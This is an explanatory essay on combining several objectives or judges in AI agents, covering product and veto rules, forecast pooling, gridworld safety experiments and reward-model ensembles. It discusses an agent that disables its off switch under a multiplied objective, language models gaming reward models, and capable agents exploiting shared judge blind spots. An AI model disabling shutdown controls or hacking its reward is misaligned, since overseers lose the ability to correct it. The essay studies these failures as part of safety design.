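The product of two negative numbers is positive. Suppose a fifth option, D, scores (2, 1) when the status quo is (5, 5). The members' changes of −3 and −4 multiply to +12, well above the +1 for option B. An agent that simply maximised the product would choose D, which is worse than the status quo for both members. With three members, it could choose an option that harms two of them and helps the third.

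Before multiplying, the agent therefore has to remove every option that makes a member lose. Counting each loss as a gain of zero is less safe, because ruin would then tie with the status quo. If the zero point is set below the status quo, the agent needs to remove only the options that take some member below that point. Every version relies on a separate check for losses to do part of what the veto does.

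Replacing each score u with e^u avoids negative numbers but removes the soft veto. Because e^u₁ × e^u₂ equals e^(u₁+u₂), the agent would rank options by the sum of the original scores.

### Garrabrant's case for geometric averaging

In the essay series *Geometric Rationality*, Scott Garrabrant (2022) argues that agents should often maximise a geometric average instead of an ordinary one. He groups Nash bargaining with other methods that do this, such as Kelly betting, in which a gambler stakes whatever share of their money makes the total grow fastest in the long run. A Kelly bettor never risks everything on a bet they could lose.

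Part of his case is that nobody knows how to compare different people's utilities. Suppose the pizza committee can have only one topping but may choose it at random. The pepperoni member scores pepperoni 10 and mushroom 0, while the mushroom member scores mushroom 1 and pepperoni 0. An agent that maximises the sum of the scores always orders pepperoni. An agent that maximises the lower of the two average scores orders pepperoni only one time in eleven, so that both members average 10/11. Both results depend on the units in which each member's scores are measured. An agent that maximises the product of the average scores orders each topping half the time, whatever the units.

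Garrabrant also shows that, once each member's scores are suitably rescaled, the lottery with the highest product also has the highest sum and the highest minimum. When the agent orders each topping half the time, the members average 5 and 0.5. Dividing the first member's scores by 5 and the second's by 0.5 makes both averages 1. On this scale, no lottery over toppings has a sum above 2 or gives both members more than 1, so the even split is best by either measure. The same holds for any committee that can randomise and can give every member a positive score. The proof uses the fact that near 1, a small change in a number almost equals the change in its logarithm. If some lottery had a higher sum on the new scale, a small step towards it would also raise the product, which is impossible because the product is already at its maximum.

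This agent strictly prefers tossing a coin to ordering either topping outright. An agent that maximises expected utility never would, because the coin toss's expected utility is the average of the two toppings' utilities, which can't be higher than both. Garrabrant accepts that his agents violate independence, meaning that a possibility two plans share can change which plan they prefer.

He gives the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing a city. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is an 80 percent chance that Bob will get a job in California, and if he does, they will move there. The following scores fit the story:

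| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 |
| California | 1 | 10 |

If the couple were choosing only between Atlanta and Boston, they would pick Boston, because its product is 4 and Atlanta's is 3. But suppose they plan before hearing whether Bob gets the job. "California, or else Atlanta" gives them averages of 1.4 and 8.2, with a product of about 11.5, while "California, or else Boston" gives 1 and 8.8, with a product of 8.8. They now prefer Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already does so well if he gets the job.

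Someone might try to exploit this by waiting until the job falls through and then charging the couple a penny to switch to Boston. Garrabrant answers that the couple wouldn't want to switch, because they would keep to the plan that was fair when they made it. *On The Independence Axiom* supports this reply with a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. An agent has to satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and judges each choice only by what can still happen. An agent that carries out its plans but still considers what might have happened can violate independence without being exploited.

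An agent that recalculates the product at each step loses this protection. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent chooses between (5, 5) and (8, 3) or between (5, 5) and (3, 8). It picks (5, 5) either way, because 25 is more than 24. But if it had planned to take the unequal option each time, both members would have expected 5.5 instead of 5. A committee that multiplies should therefore vote on whole plans, just as a committee should when it has to open a door and close it again.

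### Can an ordinary utility function do the same?

Critics of geometric averaging reply that an ordinary utility function can express the same concerns. The couple's preferences look strange only if "Atlanta" is a single outcome. If we treat "Atlanta, after Bob missed out on the job" as a different outcome from "Atlanta, when there was never a job", one utility function can represent both choices. We had to distinguish outcomes in the same way for the traveller between New York and Boston, and in both cases doing so makes the theory harder to test.

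A simpler version of the objection uses logarithms. When outcomes are certain, maximising the product is the same as maximising

w₁ log u₁(x) + w₂ log u₂(x) + … + wₙ log uₙ(x),

which is an ordinary utility function. In reply, *should we maximize the geometric expectation* argues that choosing utilities and choosing how to average them are separate decisions. Two people may agree on the utility of every outcome and still disagree about a gamble because one uses the ordinary average and the other the geometric one.

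For a committee, the difference appears only when there is risk. Two options that score (9, 1) and (1, 9) each have a product of 9. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between them, each member averages 5 and the product of the averages is 25, so an agent that multiplies averages prefers the coin toss to either option. An agent that uses the sum of logarithms is indifferent, because that sum is log 9 however the coin lands. The objection therefore succeeds for protection against ruin, which an ordinary utility function can provide, and only the preference for randomising requires more than such a function.

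Multiplying objectives is dangerous in a safety design because it can lead an agent to choose at random between a safe action and an unsafe one. Suppose an agent can finish its task only by disabling its off switch. One committee member scores 1 if the agent finishes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and another scores 1 if the switch still works and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent disables the switch with probability p, the product of the members' average scores is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. The agent therefore disables its off switch half the time, whereas under a strict veto it would leave the switch working.

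The designer can reduce this risk by scoring an unfinished task above zero. If an unfinished task scores 1 and a finished one scores 2, any chance of disabling the switch lowers the product. But if finishing more than doubles the task member's score, the agent will again risk disabling the switch. A better solution is to multiply the scores within each outcome and then average those products. Every outcome in which the switch is disabled then scores zero, so the agent leaves the switch alone as long as an unfinished task scores above zero. This is ordinary expected utility, with the product as the utility function.

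### A puzzle with two pieces

An ordinary goal sometimes leads directly to a product of the members' scores. Suppose an agent needs two missing pieces to finish a jigsaw puzzle and has time to search only one box. One member's score is the chance that the first piece is found in the box, and another's is the chance that the second is. The agent's own utility is 1 if it completes the puzzle and 0 otherwise.

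| Box | First piece | Second piece | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.09 |
| Blue | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.25 |

If the pieces ended up in the boxes independently, the product is the chance of finding both, which is the agent's expected utility. The agent should search the blue box, even though both boxes have the same sum. The same reasoning applies to any number of pieces, and to a plan that succeeds only if all its safeguards hold.

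The zero point causes no difficulty here, because a probability of zero has a fixed meaning. But the product is correct only if the chances are independent. The chance of finding both pieces in the blue box is 50 percent if it holds either both or neither, and zero if it always holds exactly one. Likewise, an engineer who multiplies the chances that two safeguards will work assumes that a single fault won't disable both.

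### Pooling the members' forecasts

Members can also be probability distributions, as in Lee, Kondor and Ngo's *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), first released in September 2025. Each member i gives every possible outcome o a probability Pᵢ(o). The outcomes could be the next words that a language model might write. There are two standard ways to combine the members, using weights βᵢ that add up to 1:

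- Linear pooling: P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o)
- Logarithmic pooling: P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Linear pooling gives the same probabilities as picking a member at random, according to the weights, and letting it decide. Logarithmic pooling is the product rule applied to probabilities, so one member can make an outcome unlikely by giving it a very low probability. Many neural networks calculate their output probabilities from raw scores, and adding several members' raw scores has the same effect as logarithmic pooling.

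Lee and colleagues measure a member's preference for an outcome by log Pᵢ(o), the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because training raises the log probability that language models give to the actual text. A member gains from pooling if its average log Pᵢ(o) is higher under the pool than under its own distribution.

The pizza committee can show how both members might gain. Suppose each thinks a pizza with both toppings is by far the most likely, but they disagree about the alternatives. With equal weights, pooling gives these results:

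| | Pepperoni only | Both toppings | Mushroom only | Each member's average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni member alone | 10% | 89.9% | 0.1% | −0.33 |
| Mushroom member alone | 0.1% | 89.9% | 10% | −0.33 |
| Linear pool | 5.05% | 89.9% | 5.05% | −0.56 |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.1% | 97.8% | 1.1% | −0.20 |

Logarithmic pooling makes each member's second choice unlikely, because the other member assigns it a probability of only 0.1 percent. Most of the probability that the second choices lose goes to the pizza with both toppings, and both members gain. Linear pooling makes each member's least likely pizza about fifty times more likely, which leaves both members worse off.

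The paper proves that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Member i's gain is

H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL measures how much the pool differs from the member's distribution and is never negative, so a member can gain only if the pool is less spread out than its own distribution. But a linear pool is always at least as spread out as its members are on average, so they can't all gain.

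With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't help everyone either, because the pooled probability of each outcome lies between the members' own probabilities. If two members favour the same outcome, pooling gives it a lower probability than the more confident member did. If they favour different outcomes, pooling gives each member's favourite a lower probability than that member did.

Lee and colleagues prove that, when there are three or more outcomes, for any number of members there are distributions and weights that make every member strictly better off under logarithmic pooling. They also prove that for some groups, no choice of positive weights makes every member better off. Even when a member that is itself a pool gains, one of its own subagents can lose.

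These gains are also a poor guide to safety. A member gains when the pool becomes more certain of what that member already considered likely, whether or not it is good. If the pizza with both toppings were a harmful outcome instead, the numbers in the table would be the same, and both members would gain as the probability of harm rose from 89.9 to 97.8 percent. Gains are measured against each member's own distribution rather than the status quo, so a gain doesn't mean that the member would have approved the change under a veto.

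Giving a benevolent member more weight can also have the unwelcome effect of strengthening a member with opposing tendencies. Suppose a designer increases the benevolent member's weight but keeps the agent's overall behaviour almost the same. Lee and colleagues show that if the change in behaviour is small enough compared with the increase in weight, other weights must change to cancel the benevolent member's extra influence. Either members with similar tendencies lose weight or a member with opposing tendencies gains some.

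## How have hard and soft vetoes performed in trained systems?

Both kinds of veto have worked in small tests, and neither is clearly better. Hard vetoes keep simulated agents safe by the end of training, but they can stop an agent from doing anything useful while it learns. Soft vetoes can speed up learning, but their strictness depends on the units used to measure each objective. For language models, letting the harshest of several judges decide works better than relying on one judge, but usually no better than averaging their scores.

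### Safety first, up to a threshold

Researchers often test agents with several objectives in gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves from square to square and learns by trial and error. The agent estimates how much reward will follow each action on each square, and corrects these estimates as it learns. An agent with a task objective and a safety objective keeps separate estimates for the two, so it needs a rule for choosing between a fast action and a safe one.

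Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, tested rules that put safety first. Under their safety reward, the agent loses points when it disturbs something and regains them when it puts things right. Over an episode (one attempt at the task), these points add up to the difference between the first state and the last, so the agent can't gain points by repeatedly making a mess and clearing it up.

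In thresholded lexicographic ordering, the designer sets a threshold τ for safety. Let a(x) be the expected safety score of plan x and t(x) its expected task score. The agent prefers x to y if

min(a(x), τ) > min(a(y), τ),

or if these two numbers are equal and t(x) > t(y). Safety above the threshold earns no extra credit. In the following example, the safety score is minus the average number of breakages and τ is −0.2.

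| Plan | Safety score | Safety score after the cap | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Work carefully | −0.1 | −0.2 | 30 |
| Work fast | −0.21 | −0.21 | 45 |

The agent works carefully. Under a strict veto with waiting as the status quo, it would wait instead, because even careful work sometimes breaks something. The threshold therefore works like a veto that allows small losses, but only safety can block a plan. If no plan meets the threshold, the agent picks the one with the best safety score, however bad.

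### Stuck with two bottles

One of the test worlds, Breakable Bottles, is a corridor of five squares. The agent has to carry two bottles from one end to the other. It can hold both at once, but then on each of the three middle squares it has a 10 percent chance of dropping one. It earns 25 points for each delivery, loses one point for each step, and loses safety points for a bottle on the ground. A score hidden from the agent also subtracts 50 points for each bottle left there.

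Carrying the bottles one at a time is the better plan. Carrying both at once saves at most eight steps, but it has a 27 percent chance of breaking a bottle, which lowers the hidden score by about 13.6 points on average.

An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes pick up both bottles, and it can't put one down again. Each step towards the destination then risks a breakage. If that risk takes the safety estimate below the threshold, the agent stays where it is, because standing still breaks nothing. It loses a task point at every step, but under the rule task points don't count until safety reaches the threshold.

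This deadlock happened because the agent was exploring. Agents in these tests take fewer random actions as training goes on, so they eventually stop picking up the second bottle and getting stuck. An agent that could predict the trap would avoid it from the start. But even a capable agent could get stuck if someone else put it where every way forward carried some risk.

### Errors near the threshold

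Vamplew and colleagues also found that small errors in the agent's estimates can make these rules fail. With only one objective, a small error can at worst make the agent choose an action almost as good as the best one, but near a threshold the same error can lead to a very different outcome. In the table above, underestimating the breakages from fast work by 0.02 would let that plan pass, and the agent would break about twice as much as it would by working carefully.

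Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, measured how much this matters in a game called Space Traders. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back, choosing a direct route, an indirect route or teleportation for each leg. The designer wants the fastest plan that succeeds at least 88 percent of the time. These are five of the nine possible plans:

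| Way out | Way back | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Indirect | Teleport | 85% | 12 |
| Direct | Direct | 81% | 12.6 |

The best plan is to fly out directly and return indirectly, but only one of 20 training runs ended with it. Thirteen ended with the slower plan of flying out indirectly and returning directly. Two ended with a plan below the threshold.

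The main cause was how the agent chooses its route home, not noise. It makes that choice only when it reaches planet B, without counting any risk it took on the way out. From there, the direct route has a 90 percent chance of success, which passes the threshold, so the agent always returns directly. Flying directly both ways would succeed only 81 percent of the time, so the agent has to fly out indirectly to meet the threshold. When Ding and colleagues reduced the noise by gradually shrinking the agent's corrections to its estimates, all 20 runs settled on this slower plan.

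The researchers then penalized the agent for losing the ship, which let it account for the risk of the outward journey at planet B. Ten of 20 runs found the best plan, and all 20 did when the corrections also shrank over time. But when they added a stop on the direct route out, which delayed the penalty, none of 20 runs found the best plan. A different algorithm, which also tracked average results across all episodes, succeeded in 15 of 20 runs of the original game.

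A limit on the risk of a whole plan is therefore hard to enforce one step at a time, which is another reason for a committee to vote on whole plans. Ding and colleagues used a simple table of estimates. They expect noise to cause more trouble in agents that use neural networks, because the networks' approximations add further errors.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, found another failure in a maze where reaching the goal takes priority over avoiding bad squares. If later rewards count for less, an agent some distance from the goal always falls short of its threshold, so it hurries there and ignores the bad squares. If later rewards count in full, every action meets the threshold, so the agent never has to reach the goal.

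Their alternative changes the agent's behaviour in small steps. It allows a step only if the angle between the step and each protected objective's preferred direction is smaller than 90 degrees by a set margin. Without the margin, a large enough step at almost 90 degrees could still lower an objective's score. Seven of ten training runs produced an agent that succeeded in 90 percent of test episodes when the safety objective came first, and four of ten did when the goal came first. The method can therefore handle tasks on which the older one fails, but not yet reliably.

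### A softer rule

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, replaced the threshold with a smooth curve. Their best-performing rule is SFELLA, short for "split-function exp-log loss aversion". It converts each objective's score x into

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if x is 0 or below.

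The agent then adds up the converted scores. Each additional unit of gain counts for less, while the penalty for a loss grows exponentially with its size. If there are gains on every objective, this amounts to adding 1 to each original score and multiplying the results. The next table shows how large a gain on one objective must be to make up for a loss on another.

| Loss on one objective | Converted score | Gain needed on another |
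|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | −0.65 | 0.91 |
| 1 | −1.72 | 4.6 |
| 2 | −6.39 | 594 |
| 3 | −19.1 | 194 million |

Under SFELLA, a gain of about the same size can offset a small loss, but a loss of 3 is close to an absolute veto. SFELLA therefore depends heavily on the choice of units. Measuring the same outcomes in units a tenth the size turns a loss of 0.3 into a loss of 3. A strict veto doesn't have this problem. SFELLA was intended for scores that mostly lie between −3 and 3, but the scores in the test worlds varied much more.

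A full comparison with the thresholded rule used four gridworlds. Two were Breakable Bottles and a version of it in which dropped bottles stay intact and the agent can pick them up. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way without getting it stuck in a corner. In Doors, the agent can walk around a corridor in ten moves, go through the doors and leave them open in six, or go through and close them behind it in eight. The designers want it to take the eight-move route.

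Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then completed another 100 without learning, and every experiment ran 100 times. By the end, SFELLA and the thresholded rule performed equally well in three of the four worlds, but the thresholded rule did better in the fourth, Sokoban.

The clearest difference appeared during training in Breakable Bottles, where SFELLA learned faster than the thresholded rule. In some runs, the thresholded rule's task score stopped improving around episode 2,000 and caught up with SFELLA's only around episode 4,000. SFELLA's safety score also improved slightly sooner, so it did not learn the task faster by neglecting safety. Faster learning matters most for an agent that trains in the real world rather than in a simulator, because its mistakes do real damage.

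SFELLA avoids getting stuck because it heavily penalizes large losses on the task objective as well as on safety. Suppose an agent is holding two bottles and expects to lose 0.27 safety points by moving on, or five task points by staying put. SFELLA converts the safety loss to about −0.3 and the task loss to −147, so the agent moves. But the same feature could be dangerous in other settings, because an agent that falls far behind on its task might take serious risks to catch up.

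To test whether the smooth curve was responsible, the researchers rounded the scores to increasingly coarse steps before converting them. In Breakable Bottles, SFELLA's performance fell as the steps grew, which fits the idea that it learns quickly because it can respond to small improvements. But in the version with unbreakable bottles, coarser safety scores helped slightly.

The researchers also expected SFELLA to do better than the thresholded rule when they changed the scale of the rewards. They multiplied the safety reward by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100 in each of the four worlds, which gave 16 cases. During training, SFELLA did better in five cases and worse in two, so support for their prediction was mixed. A threshold may offer some protection against badly scaled rewards, because the agent ignores any safety score beyond it.

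A soft veto can also be too strict. In another gridworld, agents collected food, drink and gold, and collecting one could use up the others. The researchers compared SFELLA with an older rule that uses the exponential curve for gains as well as losses, so that even a huge gain adds almost nothing. When a visit to the gold square yielded 16 times as much as a visit to the food square, the SFELLA agent spent about 258 of its last 5,000 steps on gold, compared with 40 for the other agent. Beyond a certain point, the agent with the older rule visited the gold less often as the gold's value rose. Collecting more gold left the SFELLA agent with slightly less food and drink.

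### One objective that overrules the rest

The designers of these rules have warned that an objective with extreme losses gains an effective veto over the others. Suppose an agent has ten objectives and a plan would lose 5 points on one of them. Under SFELLA, each of the other nine would have to gain about 13 million points to make up for it. This veto is useful if the loss is a real disaster, but an objective also gets it if its scale is wrong or its sensor is faulty.

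The problem grows with the number of objectives, because each new one is another possible source of extreme losses. Smith and colleagues expect that an agent with dozens of objectives and a rule based only on the lowest score would choose "no action" most of the time. They hope a softer rule would let the agent act more often without adding much risk, but their gridworlds had only two or three objectives. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) write in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that most work in the field uses two to four objectives, and that larger numbers may need fundamentally different methods. They point out that one well-known theory of human values would need ten.

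The gridworlds also leave out the difficulty of deciding what to protect. In Breakable Bottles, the safety reward tracks exactly what the hidden score penalises, so the experiment tests how well a rule balances the right objectives, not whether a designer would find them. The agent in these worlds cannot mislead anyone or change its own objectives either. A rule that fails in such an easy setting probably has a real flaw, but success there is weak evidence that the rule would restrain a capable agent.

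### Taking the lowest of several scores

Researchers have tested a related rule on language models, which produce more complicated outputs. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so that its scores keep rising while its answers get worse. This is called overoptimisation or reward hacking.

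One remedy is to train several reward models and use the lowest score. If one model scores a bad answer too high, the answer is still rejected as long as another model scores it correctly. These models all estimate the same thing and differ only in their errors, whereas the members of a pizza committee may want different things.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained groups of five smaller reward models on its preferences. In some tests they reversed a quarter of the preferences, because human judges often disagree. A language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and they kept the answer with the best combined score.

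Groups of five reward models did better than single models by up to about 30 percent with clean data and 75 percent with noisy data. The gains were this large whether the group's score was the lowest score, the average, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With noisy data, choosing by the average eventually made the answers worse, but the two more cautious rules, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty, prevented this.

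When Coste and colleagues trained the language model on the scores instead of choosing among its answers, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, this penalty had to be 20 times larger, and the answers were noticeably worse.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and came to a less favourable view of the lowest score. They had a language model write 64 summaries of each text, or 32 replies to each request, and kept the one with the best combined score. A larger reward model then judged how often the chosen output beat one from the original language model. These are the results for their largest groups of five:

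| Combined score | Summaries | Assistant's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Average minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Lowest | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| One model alone | 85.3% | 77.9% |

Using the lowest of five reward models' scores worked better than using a single model, but worse than the other ways of combining the five. The differences were small, and with the smallest reward models the lowest score did slightly better than the average on summaries. The choice of models mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. The models in each group in the table were pretrained separately. When all five shared the same pretraining, the average rule won only 87.3 percent of the time on summaries, less than the lowest-score rule achieved with separately pretrained models.

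Simple statistics suggest why the average does well. Suppose five models score an answer with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The error in the average then has a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.67 for the lowest score. The lowest score is also biased downward, but equally for every answer, so the bias doesn't affect the ranking. The average is therefore better when errors are ordinary noise, but the lowest score is better when an answer exploits a serious flaw in one model. If that model scores the answer ten points too high, the average rises by two points, while the lowest score rises only if the flawed model would otherwise have given it.

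Reward models also need a common zero point before anyone can compare their scores. Training on people's choices between two answers fixes only the difference between the answers' scores, so one model might score every answer to a question ten points higher than the other models do. Taking the lowest score would then ignore that model completely. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores close to zero.

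None of these rules removes errors that all the models share. For example, an assistant trained with a group of five models used lists in about half of its replies, compared with 8 percent in the human preference data.

### Asking for good answers on every measure

Reward models can also measure different things, such as how helpful and how harmless an answer is. Adding their scores lets a very helpful answer make up for being harmful. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead first convert each score rᵢ into

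log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ^ref).

Here rᵢ^ref is the score of a reference answer on the same measure, and σ converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, as in the jigsaw puzzle. If the judgements are independent, the result is the probability that the new answer beats the reference on every measure.

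Suppose one answer has a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on each of two measures, and another has chances of 45 and 99 percent. Their raw scores have the same sum, so ordinary training doesn't favour either. Multiplying each answer's two chances gives 0.81 and 0.45, so the new method raises the odds of producing the balanced answer rather than the other by a factor of about 1.8.

The method works as a soft veto because no probability can exceed 100 percent. If an answer has a 50 percent chance of being judged better than the reference on each measure, the product is 25 percent. Another answer can't reach that product if its chance of being judged more harmless than the reference is below 25 percent, however helpful it is.

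The reference sets the zero point for each score. Wang and colleagues used refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness, and for helpfulness they used an estimate of the score that only the best 15 percent of the original model's answers would beat. Once an answer is well above the reference, further improvement adds very little reward, which also reduces the incentive to exploit the reward model. Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99 to 99.9 percent makes it ten times as likely under ordinary training, but only 1.01 times as likely under this method.

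Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to be both helpful and harmless. Their method did substantially better than adding raw scores, whatever the penalty for moving away from the original model. Models trained on raw sums usually did poorly on one of the two measures. The result supports soft vetoes more directly than the tests with five similar judges do, because helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, but it covers only those two measures.

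### From scoring answers to stopping actions

These experiments are from 2023 and 2024 and used much smaller models than today's. Groups of reward models were still in use at the end of 2025, when *UMM-RM* (2025) listed them among the main remedies for reward hacking. Many of the newer methods it describes aim to reduce the computing power these groups need. Some give one shared network several outputs, each with its own score, and others train a small set of extra weights for each member. But sharing a network may make the members more alike, and that similarity weakened the groups that Eisenstein and colleagues tested. Another method averages the weights of several reward models into one model, which gives a single score and leaves no separate members to veto an answer.

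A low score from a reward model is also weaker than a veto, because the lowest-score rule still returns the least bad summary when all 64 are bad. To turn the rule into a veto, a designer would have to set a minimum score and let the system abstain, as Kalai and colleagues' procedure can, when no answer reaches it. The designer would then have to decide how often the system may refuse, and tests in which the system always returns an answer can't measure that.

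A capable agent would exploit its judges' mistakes more than these experiments did. Choosing the best of 64 answers can exploit only the mistakes the judges make on those 64. An agent that plans its actions can search for an option that every judge overrates, and it may find one that no random sample would contain. A person can also check an answer before anyone uses it, but an agent may take an irreversible action before anyone sees that the scores were wrong.

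## Does agreement among the members show that an action is safe?

Agreement is weak evidence of safety unless the members agree for compatible reasons and tend to make different mistakes. Members with conflicting forecasts can approve a plan that is bound to harm one of them, and those who share a forecast can all overlook the same danger. Consensus sampling, a procedure that limits the damage from a few bad AI models, works only if the good ones behave alike.

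### A bet that every member approves

Suppose two committee members each have some money and disagree about whether an event X will happen. The first is 90 percent sure that it will, and the second is 90 percent sure that it won't. Someone offers them a bet in which the loser pays the winner 1, and each member pays a fee of 0.5 to take part. Each member expects to gain

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.3,

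so neither vetoes the bet. But the stakes only move money from one member to the other, and the fees go to the organiser. Together the members lose 1 whatever happens.

The organiser can repeat this with a new event each time, as long as the members keep disagreeing. The earlier result that no trader can drain a veto committee doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the members expect the same consequences from each trade.

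In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls unanimity spurious when the members prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In his example, a small, poor country is deciding whether to build a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and ideas that the old way of life will disappear, and they want that. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Both groups want the bridge, but they disagree about what it will do and about what would be good.

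Mongin argues that when people support the bridge for conflicting reasons, their agreement gives an outside observer no reason to support it. An observer who relies only on the people's preferences and reasons has no basis for judging the bridge. The agreement isn't evidence against the bridge either.

### Ruling out bets

Requiring a committee's members to agree about every probability before it acts would block many sensible plans. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) propose a milder test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Every member affected by a plan must prefer it on its own forecast, and there must also be at least one single forecast on which they would all prefer it, even if none of them holds that forecast.

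The bet on X fails because no single probability of X would let both members gain on average. The first member gains only if the probability is above 75 percent, and the second only if it is below 25 percent.

An investment can pass even when the members' forecasts differ widely. Suppose an entrepreneur thinks her company has a 90 percent chance of success, and an investor thinks the chance is 30 percent. He provides $1 million in return for half the profit, so he gains $4.5 million if the company succeeds and loses his $1 million if it fails. He benefits on average whenever the chance of success is above about 18 percent. She risks none of her own money, so she benefits at any chance above zero. They would therefore both accept the deal even if they agreed on the chance of success, as long as it was above about 18 percent.

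Gilboa and colleagues also prove that a plan passes the second part of the test if and only if, for every weighting of the affected members, the weighted sum of their scores rises in at least one possible state of the world. The bet on X fails because, with equal weights, it lowers the sum in both states. This part of the test uses only the members' utility functions, so a designer who wrote those functions can run it without knowing what the members believe.

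The test is lenient, however. Mongin's bridge would probably pass, because both groups might want it if they thought it had a small chance of ending the old way of life. A plan can also pass because of a possibility that every member rules out. Suppose two investors each have 2 and are considering a joint project:

| State of the world | First investor ends with | Second investor ends with |
|---|---|---|
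| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

The first investor is certain of state 1 and the second is certain of state 2, so both want to invest. The project passes the test because both would gain on average if the three states were equally likely. But both investors think state 3 is impossible, and if they are right, one of them is sure to lose. Gilboa and colleagues accept this result, reasoning that if some members must be wrong, all of them may be wrong.

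In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) consider a stricter test, under which every member must gain according to every member's forecast. The $1 million investment still passes. But suppose the entrepreneur also had to work 16 hours a day for three years, which she thinks worthwhile only because she is so confident. The deal would then fail, because she would be worse off according to the investor's forecast. In a veto committee, this test lets the most pessimistic forecast protect every member, but it also makes deadlock more likely, because with ten members and ten forecasts an action must pass 100 checks instead of ten.

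Unsure members can produce spurious unanimity even if they share the same range of forecasts. Ann, the politician from an earlier example, would gain 30 or lose 70 from a reform and puts her chance of gaining at 20 to 80 percent. Kurata and Nakamura add a second politician, Bob, who considers the same range plausible but would lose 70 if Ann gains and gain 30 if she loses. Neither is sure that the present policy is at least as good, since Ann gains on average if her chance is 80 percent and Bob gains on average if it is 20 percent. But their payoffs add up to −40 either way. A committee that counted "not sure it's a loss" as approval would adopt the reform, so an unsure member should be able to block a change.

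### Evidence that a vote leaves out

Members may also be wrong together because each has seen only part of the evidence. Suppose a pump has two valves, each with a 10 percent chance of being faulty. Running the pump is safe if one valve is faulty, but it floods the building if both are. Two members inspect one valve each, and both find a fault. Each then puts the chance of a flood at 10 percent, because that is the chance that the other valve is also faulty.

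Averaging their forecasts also gives 10 percent. But a member that had found a sound valve would have put the chance of a flood at zero, so anyone who knows how the members reached their forecasts can work out that a flood is certain. Mongin makes the same point with two people who each draw a ball from an urn.

The members can correct the mistake by sharing their forecasts, since each then learns that the other also found a fault. Mongin suspects that harder cases need several rounds of sharing. A committee that collects only yes and no votes doesn't learn about the faults, because a member willing to accept a 10 percent risk votes yes whether its valve is faulty or sound.

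### Shared blind spots

A designer can prevent bets between members by giving them all the same forecast, but then they all share its errors. Even members with separate forecasts may have some errors in common.

Suppose each of five committee members misses 10 percent of harmful plans. If their errors are independent, all five miss the same plan with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 harmful plans. Now suppose all five share a blind spot that covers 2 percent of harmful plans. Each member still misses 10 percent overall, but about 2 percent of harmful plans now get past all five, 2,000 times as many as before. Adding fifty more members with the same blind spot would hardly change this figure.

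We can use these numbers to work out how much a unanimous vote should reassure us. Suppose one proposal in ten is harmful and the members approve every safe one.

| Who approves the plan | Chance that it is harmful |
|---|---|
| Nobody has voted yet | 1 in 10 |
| One member | about 1 in 90 |
| Five members with a shared blind spot | about 1 in 450 |
| Five members with independent errors | about 1 in 900,000 |

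The four extra members make the committee about five times safer than a single member, not ten thousand times.

The more plans a planner tries, the more likely it is to hit the blind spot. If it proposes 100 different harmful plans, and each has a 2 percent chance of falling into the blind spot, the chance that at least one gets through is 87 percent.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

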